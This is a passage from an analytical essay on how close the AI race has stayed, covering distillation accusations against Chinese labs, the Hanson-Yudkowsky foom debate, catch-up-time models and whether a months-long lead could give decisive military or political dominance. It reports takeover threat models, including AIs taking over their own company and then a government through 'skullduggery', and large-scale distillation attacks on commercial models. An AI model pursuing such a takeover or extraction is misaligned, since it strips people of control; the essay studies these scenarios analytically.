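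Nearly all of this evidence comes from the accusers. Anthropic competes with these companies and used its February post to argue for export controls on chips. It identified them from account and network records that outsiders can't inspect. However, OpenAI and Google have independently reported similar activity, and Anthropic's account is specific enough that inventing it would be risky. It's reasonable to believe that large-scale distillation took place, but the number of exchanges is weak evidence of how much it improved the Chinese models.

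### The dispute over Kimi K3

The argument became most heated in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Within about a week, Michael Kratsios, Donald Trump's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful public model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in an interview that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained K3 on OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*).

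In *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reports that several AI researchers called the accusation "political" or "reckless" and objected that officials had given no evidence for it. They also disputed the word "theft", since nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, pointed out that Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. A few days later, China's Ministry of Commerce made a similar argument about timing in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The ministry added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, but named none.

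Xian's argument is good but incomplete. Moonshot could not have pretrained K3 in 15 days, so K3's basic abilities can't have come from Fable. But fine-tuning is much quicker. The final training of R1 took about 80 hours, so a late round of fine-tuning on Fable's outputs would have been possible. Moonshot could also have distilled older Claude models long before Fable came out.

The September disclosures make that second possibility the more likely one. Anthropic attributed 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot, and described them as mainly an effort to copy its Opus models. The only attempt to copy Fable that it described was by Zhipu AI, which gave up. Anthropic's evidence therefore supports the charge that Moonshot distilled Claude, but not Kratsios's claim about Fable.

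On 30 September, OpenAI made its own accusation, saying that people working for Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of attempts to extract its models' reasoning. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) noted that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for this. The main burst of activity, 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users, came on 24 and 25 July, more than a week after K3's release, so it can't have contributed to K3.

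### How much compute distillation saves

Epoch AI has made the most careful public estimate of the effect, but regards its own evidence as weak. It compared the R1-Qwen students with ordinary models that had the same scores. The students needed several times less pretraining compute on GPQA and at least hundreds of times less on MATH. Such a large difference suggests that the result depends heavily on the choice of test. Epoch AI therefore looked for cases in which a student had kept most of its teacher's ability across many subjects.

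Epoch AI concluded from two rough guides that distillation might cut the compute a follower needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. First, the open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of Olmo's training process, so it can account for at most a sixfold reduction in training tokens. Second, OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, yet people preferred the full GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do considerably worse on some benchmarks, however, especially those that require recalling facts.

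The amount of data is unlikely to be an obstacle. DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen with 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. Nathan Lambert suggested that each exchange with Claude contained about 10,000 tokens. If so, and if MiniMax had at least 10 million exchanges, it could have collected 100 billion tokens, which Lambert thought would be enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February account would amount to only 1.5 billion tokens, less than it used for Qwen. Alibaba's 151 million would amount to 1.5 trillion, about a tenth of the text on which DeepSeek pretrained V3. Epoch AI made its estimate in April, before Anthropic published the larger figures.

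Suppose again that the level a given budget can reach grows 16-fold a year, so that a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute is about ten months behind. If distillation cuts the follower's compute needs threefold, the tenfold gap effectively shrinks to 3.3-fold, and the lag falls to log 3.3 ÷ log 16 years, or about five months. By the same reasoning, if Chinese companies had been getting a threefold saving all along, their average lag of seven months would have been about a year without it. These numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that distillation could account for a large part of the catching up, but not all of it.

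Toner came to a similar view from different evidence. She told the Senate in April that distillation clearly helped Chinese companies but was probably not the main reason they could follow so quickly. She thought several other factors mattered at least as much, including the skill of Chinese researchers and other ways of obtaining secrets. In 2023, for example, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how the company developed its technology. The security agencies' phrase "critical core" implies a larger role for distillation than Toner gave it. The agencies had seen more months of activity and perhaps classified evidence, but the public request counts don't show how much the resulting models gained.

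In June 2026, Microsoft reported that it had trained a reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, from scratch without distilling any other company's models (Microsoft AI, 2026). The model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, so distillation isn't necessary for near-perfect results on exam-style mathematics. It scored 52.8% on the coding test SWE-bench Pro, well below the best score OpenAI has reported, 80.3%. Microsoft has far more computing power than the Chinese start-ups, so its success doesn't show that they could have managed without distillation.

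### Catching up and overtaking

Distillation is much better suited to catching up than to taking the lead. The first loss formula reaches zero when the student behaves exactly like the teacher, so perfect training would only match the teacher. A developer can do slightly better by keeping only the teacher's correct answers or by combining several teachers, but to go much further, the student has to learn something that no teacher has shown it.

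Epoch AI, citing Lambert, argues that a model needs to learn from its own attempts on a large scale, usually through reinforcement learning, to reason well across many kinds of task, so followers will still have to build practice environments and pay for the training. In the R1 paper, DeepSeek also thought that further advances might still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning, even though distillation had worked so well on its small models.

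A teacher model can help with this work too. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to develop its reinforcement-learning environments, and Zhipu AI used it to write tasks and judge other models' answers. Distillation may also help a follower overtake indirectly, because catching up with less compute leaves more for its own research. But none of the Chinese companies had taken first place on Epoch's index by May 2026, despite at least a year and a half of the activity that the security agencies described.

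Distillation may have kept more companies close to the leaders, but there is little sign that it kept the leaders so close to one another. The accusations concern Chinese companies, whereas the closest race was among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which matched one another within a median of 84 days. At least one of those matches, GPT-5.2's, came too soon after the rival's release for copying to explain it.

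Followers who rely on distillation also depend on their rivals. Kratsios argued in April that the abilities of distilled models might not last as American companies got better at detecting and limiting distillation, according to *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (Axios, 2026). Zhipu AI's experience supports this somewhat. Anthropic said that its safeguards had spoiled Zhipu's attempt to copy Fable's hacking ability, after which Zhipu turned to other models. Yet by September, Anthropic was warning that Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026). Anthropic had seen no attempt to distil Mythos, which is not open to the public, so other models and Zhipu's own training had apparently been enough. If the leaders stopped selling their best models, followers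 could still distil whatever remained on sale, but they would have to make the rest of the progress themselves.

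## Which arguments for a single leader does the record count against?

The short leads of 2022 to 2025 are evidence only against theories that predicted long leads. People have expected a single leader for at least three reasons, and each implied something different about these years. Some thought a small team would find a key insight and move far ahead of everyone else. Others thought that whoever got ahead early would use its money, data and customers to stay ahead. A third group thinks the race can remain close until AI does most AI research, and that the leader will pull away only then.

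### A key insight in a small team

Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1*, recalls that a decade or two ago people often discussed a scenario in which a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent very quickly. Its best-known advocate was Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In late 2008 he debated it with the economist Robin Hanson in blog posts that MIRI later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI's sudden, rapid growth in ability.

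Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which uses the tools it invents to invent better ones, keeps its main improvements to itself, and emerges able to dominate most industries. He then described a real case that came close. Douglas Engelbart understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never dominated anything. Hanson's explanation was that a useful tool needs "thousands of small insights" as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually build up across a large community of builders and users.

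Yudkowsky thought AI would be different. He believed that intelligence depended mostly on architecture, and architecture mostly on deep insights, so a small group of programmers could supply the missing insights. He also expected improvements to stay with whoever made them. AI projects in 2008 used very different designs, and he argued that two AIs that had learned about the same apple would in effect store that knowledge in different languages. An AI could therefore change its own code much more easily than sell the change to another AI.

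*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) argues that the size of a lead depends on whether knowledge spreads to rivals. Although knowledge helps to produce more knowledge, the most advanced country doesn't keep pulling away from the rest, because knowledge crosses borders. China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by 3%, because China could easily import what others had already worked out. The ancestors of humans did pull away from chimpanzees, because their genetic improvements never reached the chimpanzee gene pool. Advances might spread between AI projects as they do between countries, or stay within one project as genetic improvements stay within a species.

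Yudkowsky sketched an extreme "local" scenario and an extreme "global" one. In the local scenario, the few leading projects publish little, and one of them makes a basic improvement that no other project has. Its AI begins to improve itself, and a rival that was seven days behind falls so far behind that the leader can shut it down. In the global scenario, many projects with similar designs trade improvements, and nobody can solve 90% of a hard problem before somebody else has solved 88%. Yudkowsky leaned towards the local scenario.

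In 2008 Hanson listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. The lead should be larger if quality depends on a few crucial choices, if earlier wins help produce later ones, or if some competitors have far more resources than others. It should be smaller if information leaks or competitors share standards. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added others, including "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output feeds into its next improvement. The two disagreed mainly about how strong each factor would be in AI.

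### The case for many competitors

Hanson argued that almost every new technology first appears in a "dizzying variety of styles" and then settles into a standard form. He expected the same of AI, which would make improvements easier to copy. Hanson (2023) later wrote in *What are reasonable AI fears* that very lumpy advances, technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long are each quite rare. A sudden leap by one project would need all three at once. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he based this partly on citation counts, which show no field where a few papers account for most of the progress, and on studies that find most innovation consists of many small improvements.

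A commenter on Hanson's 2023 essay objected that these rare properties may occur together, since an AI that could improve itself would probably also bring fast, lumpy progress. If so, the combination is more likely than it seems when each property is considered separately.

By then Hanson was no longer the main opponent of the sudden-leap argument. He had expected the first human-level AI to come from scanned human brains, which looked less likely as machine learning improved. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the AI researcher Paul Christiano as having taken over the case for gradual progress.

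Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI before anybody builds the real one, and it will already be transforming the economy and military power. He adds that if someone can raise a given sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier somebody could have raised half as much to train an AI that could merely transform it, and profited in the meantime. He concludes that whoever builds the first AGI will face rivals with systems that are nearly as good.

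Christiano's "slow" takeoff is still very fast by ordinary standards. He predicted that world output would double over four years before it first doubled in one year. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* quotes him as expecting something "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". The post argues against a view that people often draw from his work, that growth will be continuous, technology will spread through trade and theft, and coalitions will form against any front-runner.

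Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned a different part of Yudkowsky's argument in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He doubted that advanced AI had to be a single agent that rewrites itself. He expected "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each perform a limited range of tasks, including developing new systems. AI would still speed up AI research, but through tools spread across many teams. No single machine could then leap ahead, although a company with exclusive use of the best tools still might.

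### How the key-insight argument fared

The record from 2022 to 2025 contradicts Yudkowsky's local scenario on three points: designs did not stay incompatible, a modest amount of computing power was not enough, and developers with a major insight could not keep it to themselves.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate posted on the discussion site LessWrong, gives Hanson a slight advantage overall. It credits Yudkowsky with two clear successes. He expected AI to arrive before brain emulation, and he dismissed Cyc, a project Hanson admired that tried to build AI by entering millions of facts by hand. But Hanson did better on the points that bear on whether one developer can gain a large lead. Most AI developers now use one design, the Transformer, so an improvement to it can help almost any of them. The computing power used in machine-learning training runs also doubled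 about every six months between 2012 and 2020, and the review judges that this growth was nearly always essential to progress in those years. That counts against Yudkowsky's guess that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996.

Several commenters disagreed with this scoring. One pointed out that companies mostly retrain their AI systems without reusing anything from old ones, which is closer to what Yudkowsky would have predicted. Another wrote that two language models can exchange knowledge only by training one on the other's outputs. These are fair objections if the question is whether AIs can share knowledge with one another. But the size of a lead depends on whether improvements reach other companies, and they did, through papers, staff who changed jobs, and distillation, which is the training on outputs that the second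 commenter described.

A third commenter thought that sending the Transformer paper back to 2008 would have sped up AI more than sending modern chips. That may be right, and it would support Yudkowsky's belief in the power of insights. But Google published the paper in 2017, and its rivals were among the companies that gained most from it.

OpenAI's reasoning models provide the best test of the argument. They produced the largest jump of the period, so a single idea did open a real gap, and progress was lumpier than Hanson's account suggests. In 2008 Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but "hardly unheard-of". OpenAI kept the details of its method secret, but this gained it only a few months. Yudkowsky's argument failed because OpenAI could not keep others from using its idea.

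Its supporters can reply that the decisive insight has not come yet. One commenter on the review held that language models are not the way to AGI, and the record cannot rule out a future method that works much better and is much harder to copy. But anyone who holds this view after 2025 needs a reason to think the next big idea will spread more slowly than the last few did. The review also quotes a different defence from Yudkowsky, who thinks recent progress needed so much computing power because of the "cognitive limitations of the researchers", not because of a basic fact about computer science. A much better researcher might then find methods that need far less. But if that researcher is an AI, the leap comes after AI has taken over AI research, a period the record does not cover.

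### How early lock-in fared

The case for early lock-in is based on other factors from Hanson's list: unequal resources, earlier wins that help produce later ones, and users' preference for whatever others already use. A better model attracts customers, and the developer uses their money and data to build a still better one.

In 2023 Anthropic made a prediction of this kind to investors. According to a TechCrunch report that Amadori and colleagues quote, Anthropic claimed in its pitch deck that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". The deck is an imperfect example. Anthropic was trying to raise money, and it may have had automated research partly in mind, since it also described its planned model as a step towards "AI self-teaching".

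The record counts against the prediction that lock-in would keep one company in the lead. OpenAI had the most famous product and the best model in early 2023, but it still had to keep releasing new models to stay ahead. Meta fell a generation behind despite its money.

The prediction looks more accurate as a claim about a group of companies than about a single leader. Anthropic wrote "companies" in its deck, and only three companies held first place in these years. High costs seem to have kept the leading group small, since xAI needed an enormous training run to come close to it, but they gave no member a lasting advantage over the others.

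Even the group was not completely closed. It is too early to fully judge Anthropic's claim about "subsequent cycles", but Meta recovered in 2026, and Moonshot was still only months behind near the end of the year. The danger that remains from this argument is that a group of three or four could gradually shrink to one or two if the cost of competing keeps rising.

### Why late divergence was not tested

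The third argument, which underlies the dominance doctrine, is that once AI does most AI research, the developer with the best AI will improve fastest, so even a small lead will keep growing. Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner as saying that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if there is a rapid intelligence explosion. The argument applies only once AI does most AI research, and people were still directing most of it at the end of 2025. The median lead of 84 days is therefore compatible with the argument, and a median of a week would have been too.

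Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, to explain how a process can change character at a threshold. Let k be the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. If k is below 1, each generation is smaller than the last, and one neutron leads to a limited total:

total neutrons = 1 + k + k² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

The total is 100 if k is 0.99 and 1,000 if k is 0.999. If k is even slightly above 1, the total grows until something stops it. Fermi's team pulled out a control rod in steps, and after each step but the last, the neutron level rose and then levelled off. After the last step, k reached 1.0006 and the level doubled every two minutes until they shut the reactor down. The doubling was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons appear after a delay. If the reaction hadn't needed those delayed neutrons, the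 level would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k.

In Fermi's first reactor, the neutron level flattened out each time his team pulled the control rod out further, until the last time, when it kept rising. Fermi predicted this from the physics, but someone who had only watched the neutron level might have expected it to flatten out again. Yudkowsky thinks AI could behave in a similar way, with an AI's improvements to itself dying out below some level of ability and compounding above it. If he is right, progress before the threshold is weak evidence about progress after it.

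The reactor shows that such a threshold is possible, but it isn't evidence that AI has one, and Yudkowsky says he isn't arguing by analogy. A gradualist could also point out that large effects would appear before the threshold, since the total rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000 as k rises from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999. How useful that warning is depends on how quickly k rises. Hanson objected in 2008 that growth usually involves dozens of factors that speed one another up, yet they nearly always add up to steady exponential growth. He thought a feedback loop would produce a foom only if it were much stronger than diminishing returns and other opposing effects.

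The record counts less against Yudkowsky's overall position than against his predictions about sharing, because his main argument concerns how fast an AI can improve itself, which no developer had tested by 2025. He wrote in 2013 that he expected a local takeoff mostly because he expected very large returns when an AI used its intelligence to improve itself. The variety of AI designs was a lesser reason, and he had already begun to doubt it, partly because open-source chess programs had progressed faster by sharing improvements. He argued that large enough returns would produce a single winner however freely projects shared. In an example he did not think plausible, a simple trick leads to superintelligence five seconds after someone finds it, and no rival is likely to find it in the same five seconds.

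Christiano's main forecast also remains untested. World output has not yet doubled within a four-year period, so the takeoff he described has not begun. He would have expected the close race of 2022 to 2025 at this stage, but it cannot confirm his view of what comes later. The period also did not closely match Drexler's picture of collections of specialised services, since the leading products were general-purpose models.

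### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' theorem shows how much the record should change someone's mind. Consider three hypotheses. Under "early leader", one developer gains a lasting lead before AI does most AI research, whether through an insight or through lock-in. Under "late divergence", the race stays close until AI does most of the research, and then one developer pulls away. Under "lasting parity", it stays close even after that. For each hypothesis,

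posterior = prior × probability of the record ÷ sum of the same product over all three

The prior is how likely someone thought the hypothesis was before 2022, and the posterior is how likely they should think it now. The probability of the record is the chance of seeing leads as short as those of 2022 to 2025 if the hypothesis were true. All the numbers here are illustrative rather than measured.

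If the three hypotheses have equal priors, and the probability of the record is 0.1 under early leader, 0.7 under late divergence and 0.8 under lasting parity, their posteriors are 6%, 44% and 50%. Each posterior is the hypothesis's probability of the record divided by 1.6, the sum of all three. The probability under early leader is above zero because a lasting lead might have come later. The probability under late divergence is slightly lower than under lasting parity because AI was already helping with research by 2025, so gaps might have begun to widen.

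The table shows how the result changes with other inputs.

| Change to the inputs | Early leader | Late divergence | Lasting parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 44% | 50% |
| Priors of 80%, 10% and 10% | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| Priors of 10%, 70% and 20% | 2% | 74% | 24% |
| Record has probability 0.3 under early leader | 17% | 39% | 44% |
| Record has probability 0.4 under late divergence | 8% | 31% | 62% |

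The record counts strongly against an early leader in most of these cases. Even someone who was 80% sure beforehand that there would be one should now put the probability at about a third. The record is almost as likely under late divergence (0.7) as under lasting parity (0.8), so it barely changes their relative odds. Someone who thought before 2022 that late divergence was 3.5 times as likely as lasting parity should still think it about three times as likely.

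The last row matters most for the dispute between those two hypotheses. It fits the view that AI was already doing enough research by 2025 that gaps would have visibly widened by then if they were ever going to. The fourth row fits the view that lock-in takes longer than three years to become visible.

The nine leads measured earlier all come from a period in which people did most of the research, when both hypotheses predict a close race. After the first few short leads, another one from the same period should hardly change the odds between the hypotheses. Treating the nine as independent observations, each favouring lasting parity by 8 to 7, would overstate the combined evidence for parity, putting it at about 3.3 to 1.

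## Can a lead of a few months still be decisive?

At the 2025 pace of progress, a four-month lead gave a developer a somewhat better product than its rivals. If AI were improving ten times as fast, the same four months could put the leader further ahead than GPT-5.5 Pro was of the original GPT-4. People who disagree about late divergence all describe leads in months, but they often mean different quantities.

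### Lag, gap and catch-up time

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that might agree to pause AI development. Besides calendar lag and the capability gap, the paper measures a lead by catch-up time, the number of months the leader could stop and still be ahead.

A follower six months behind might seem to need six months to reach a leader that has stopped. It may need much longer, because some of its progress comes from learning what the leader already knows, and it has less left to learn as it gets closer. In the simplest version of Gan's model, the follower's own research adds a fixed amount, a, to its capability each month, and diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of whatever gap remains. If the gap is G₀ when the leader stops, the follower draws level after

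T* = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ months, where u = δG₀ ÷ a

Here u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research, at the moment the leader stops. A follower that had been keeping pace until then was G₀ ÷ (a + δG₀) months behind. Dividing one expression by the other gives

catch-up time ÷ calendar lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

If a follower learns almost nothing from the leader, u is close to zero and the ratio of catch-up time to lag is close to 1. If four-fifths of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, u is 4 and the ratio is about 2, so a follower six months behind takes about twelve months to catch up. It closes roughly 70% of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six.

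Gan chose a six-month lag and a twelve-month catch-up time to match judgments in *How to pace the US frontier*, a policy proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The large share attributed to diffusion follows from those two numbers, and nobody has measured it directly.

Two followers with the same lag can have very different catch-up times. In the full version of the model, a follower that has as much computing power as the leader and relies entirely on its own research can match the leader's last six months of progress in 4.4 months, because it has more chips now than the leader had then. Catch-up time can also fall while the gap stays the same. If both countries pause AI progress but keep adding chips, the follower's catch-up time drops from 12 months to 5.7 months after two years.

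No leader stopped for long between 2022 and 2025, so there is no clear example of a catch-up time. By Gan's simple formula, the average Chinese lag of seven months would mean a catch-up time of about 10 months if half of the followers' progress came from diffusion, and about 14 months if four-fifths did. The leading American companies often seem to have reached the same methods independently, so their catch-up times were probably closer to their lags.

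### How a constant lag becomes a larger gap

Suppose a follower is always L months behind, and that progress becomes s times as fast for any developer whose AI reaches a certain level. The leader gets there first. For the next L months it moves at the new speed while the follower still moves at the old one. After t of those months, the gap, counted in months of progress at the old rate, is

gap = L + (s − 1) × t

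Suppose a developer with a lead of L months reaches a level of capability that makes its progress s times faster. The follower reaches the same level L months later and speeds up too. By then the gap has grown to s × L months of progress at the original speed, and it stays there for as long as both keep the new speed.

If the leader is four months ahead when its progress speeds up tenfold, its lead grows from 4 months of ordinary progress to 13 after one month, 22 after two, 31 after three and 40 after four. Forty months is slightly more than the time between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Yet the follower still reaches each level of capability only four months after the leader. Bostrom describes the same effect with two cyclists climbing a hill, one behind the other. The distance between them grows when the first passes the top and accelerates down the far side.

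The speed-up doesn't have to be sudden. In Gan's main scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, and the second half of that progress takes only about three months. By Gan's equations, a follower exactly six months behind would be only about 29% of the way there when the leader finished. Progress is measured on an arbitrary scale, but the example shows how much of it can happen in six months.

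This assumes that the follower gains nothing from the leader's faster research until its own AI is equally good. If it can rent the leader's AI, or read what the leader discovers with it, it will speed up sooner. If the follower immediately becomes f times as fast, it needs only L ÷ f months to reach the level at which the leader's fast period began. The new lag is therefore L ÷ f months, and the new gap is s × L ÷ f. The table applies this to a four-month lag and a leader that becomes ten times as fast.

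| Follower's immediate speed-up | New calendar lag | New gap, in months of ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 40 |
| Twofold | 2 months | 20 |
| Fivefold | 0.8 months | 8 |
| Tenfold, the same as the leader | 0.4 months | 4 |

A short lag can therefore mean either a huge gap or a small one. The calculation cannot show whether a tenfold speed-up will happen, or whether using AI to do AI research would also lengthen the lag.

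### Leads in past technology races

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both regarded as strategically important.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
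| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

A lag of 36 months for the fusion bomb doesn't fit the weaker Soviet test in 1953, so Bostrom was probably counting to the first full Soviet hydrogen bomb, in November 1955.

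The six lags in the table have a median of 20 months. The 84-day median among AI companies is shorter than all of them except the one for human spaceflight, but the seven-month gap between the United States and China is not unusual. Bostrom doubted that lags could shrink to almost nothing without deliberate coordination. Even a rival that can watch the leader closely may need many months to switch to a better approach.

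He thought mathematical inventions might resemble AI more closely, because nobody has to build factories to use them. Cryptographers working for the British government knew two central ideas of modern encryption by the early 1970s and kept them secret, and academics discovered the same ideas in 1976 and 1978. A similar secret lead in AI would not appear in a comparison of public models.

None of the leads in the table gave its holder control of the world, not even the 49-month American nuclear monopoly. But how far a leader can get in 49 months depends on how fast technology is changing, which the table doesn't show.

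### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

In a 2019 AI Impacts post, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's forecast of something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that even then there was at least a 30% chance that a single project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

Kokotajlo thought that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860 because of iron-hulled steamships. No country ever got 30 years ahead of all the others, but he believed that a country with such a lead would have won. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, he reasoned, the lead needed to win should shrink in proportion, to between about four months and three years. Technology projects often have leads of that size.

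He then argued that a company could keep such a lead for several years by using everything its rivals published and keeping its own discoveries secret. Spying and leaks would not become 10 to 100 times more effective just because research had, since people and institutions would work much as before. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. Investors or a government could fund the company, so it wouldn't have to reveal its methods by selling products.

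One of his numbers is wrong. He described a leading company whose lead falls from a year to six months, and said this would be like a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. Six months multiplied by 10 to 100 is only 5 to 50 years, and the lower part of that range is well short of the 30 years he thought would be enough.

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake himself. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a company has 100 secret ideas and its field produces 100 ideas a year, the company is a year ahead. If the field starts to produce 1,000 ideas a year, the same 100 secrets put the company only about five weeks ahead, and it would need 1,000 to stay a year ahead.

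He illustrated the point with two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This matches the first row of the table of speed-ups, in which each developer speeds up only through its own progress. Kokotajlo thought a more realistic company would make 10% of its discoveries itself and take 90% from public research, which acts like a strong wind pushing both cars equally. The leader then gets slightly further ahead in distance, but its lead in time becomes much shorter, much as in the last row of the table.

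One reader asked whether a decisive advantage would depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo replied that it might, and that a better model would probably work that way. This supports only part of his original argument. If nearly all the new progress comes from outside the company, the company still has little more than its original 100 secrets, which were not enough to dominate anyone before the speed-up. To dominate, it has to expand its lead in ideas greatly by producing much of the new progress itself.

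Kokotajlo concluded that his main argument had been wrong and that its corrected version supported nearly the opposite conclusion. The more widely developers share in a takeoff, the harder it is for any of them to gain a decisive advantage. He still believed that a lead of about four months to three years would be decisive if someone could keep it. He also thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably dominate. He gave no calculation for the 30%, so it is best to treat it as a guess.

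The record from before 2026 supports the correction more than the original argument. Published research, departing staff and distillation all helped followers catch up, and OpenAI could not keep reasoning models to itself for more than a few months. But this happened while companies were selling their best models and people were doing most of the research. If a leader's own AI supplied most of its new ideas and the company kept those ideas secret, followers would get less help and the first row of the table would become more realistic.

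### What a gap has to achieve

A large lead in AI capability does not by itself give a developer power over others. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* treats the claim that any AI technology could give a superpower a decisive advantage as a separate premise that needs its own defence. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it improved military power extremely quickly and undermined existing deterrents, above all nuclear ones.

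The first condition is difficult to meet because designs still have to be built. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who doubt that countries can quickly turn AI into military dominance. On this view, military strength still depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones, and robotics has progressed too slowly for AI to mass-produce them soon. A developer with a four-month lead and tenfold research speed would have designs 40 months ahead of its rival's. But if its factories still ran at their old speed, it would have had only four extra months to build anything from designs of a given standard, so its military lead would be much smaller than its research lead.

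Some routes to power need few factories. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, discusses a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. Kokotajlo imagines a company that takes over the US government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery", probably after its own AIs have taken over the company. In the discussion under Grace's summary, he compared an AI takeover with the Spanish conquests in the Americas, in which a few hundred men defeated empires with the help of local rebels. Other commenters pointed out that the Spanish had many thousands of allies and that their diseases killed huge numbers of people. The conquests are therefore poor evidence of what better technology can do alone, but they do show that a small group can win by exploiting other people's conflicts.

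Nuclear weapons are a harder obstacle. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which a state cannot remove its rivals' nuclear deterrent but can overpower them in every other way, from a "strategic monopoly", in which it can remove the deterrent too. Only a strategic monopoly would clearly meet Bostrom's standard of complete world domination. To achieve one, the leader might need to find every mobile missile launcher and missile submarine and disable them almost simultaneously, or to stop the warheads after launch. A few surviving warheads could destroy several of the leader's cities, so it would have to be very confident in a system that nobody had tested in war.

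Leopold Aschenbrenner believes that superintelligence could make such a lead decisive. In *Situational Awareness*, he writes that it will give a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", and Amadori and colleagues quote his claim that the advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that this could happen if AI located all of a rival's mobile launchers. The rival might not be able to adapt in time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. If AI found a way to track such submarines, a country that was four months behind, or even forty, could not replace them before it caught up in AI.

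However, a threatened country could respond faster than by building new submarines. It could put its missiles on higher alert or let computers decide when to launch them. Rendall and colleagues think automated launch might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. This would make domination harder and accidental war more likely. A government might also attack before the leader was ready. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that adversaries could accept a risk of nuclear war if they saw the leader's AI as a threat to their existence as independent states.

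Rivals can also try to narrow the gap. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level scale of computer security, where a developer at the top level could withstand a top-priority operation by a powerful state. Experts generally put AI companies at level two or three, and the companies could not reach level four or five within a few months. A state that stole the leader's weights could cut its lag to the time the theft took, if it had the chips and skilled staff to run the model. It could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. Better AI might improve the leader's defences, but nobody knows yet whether it will help attackers or defenders more.

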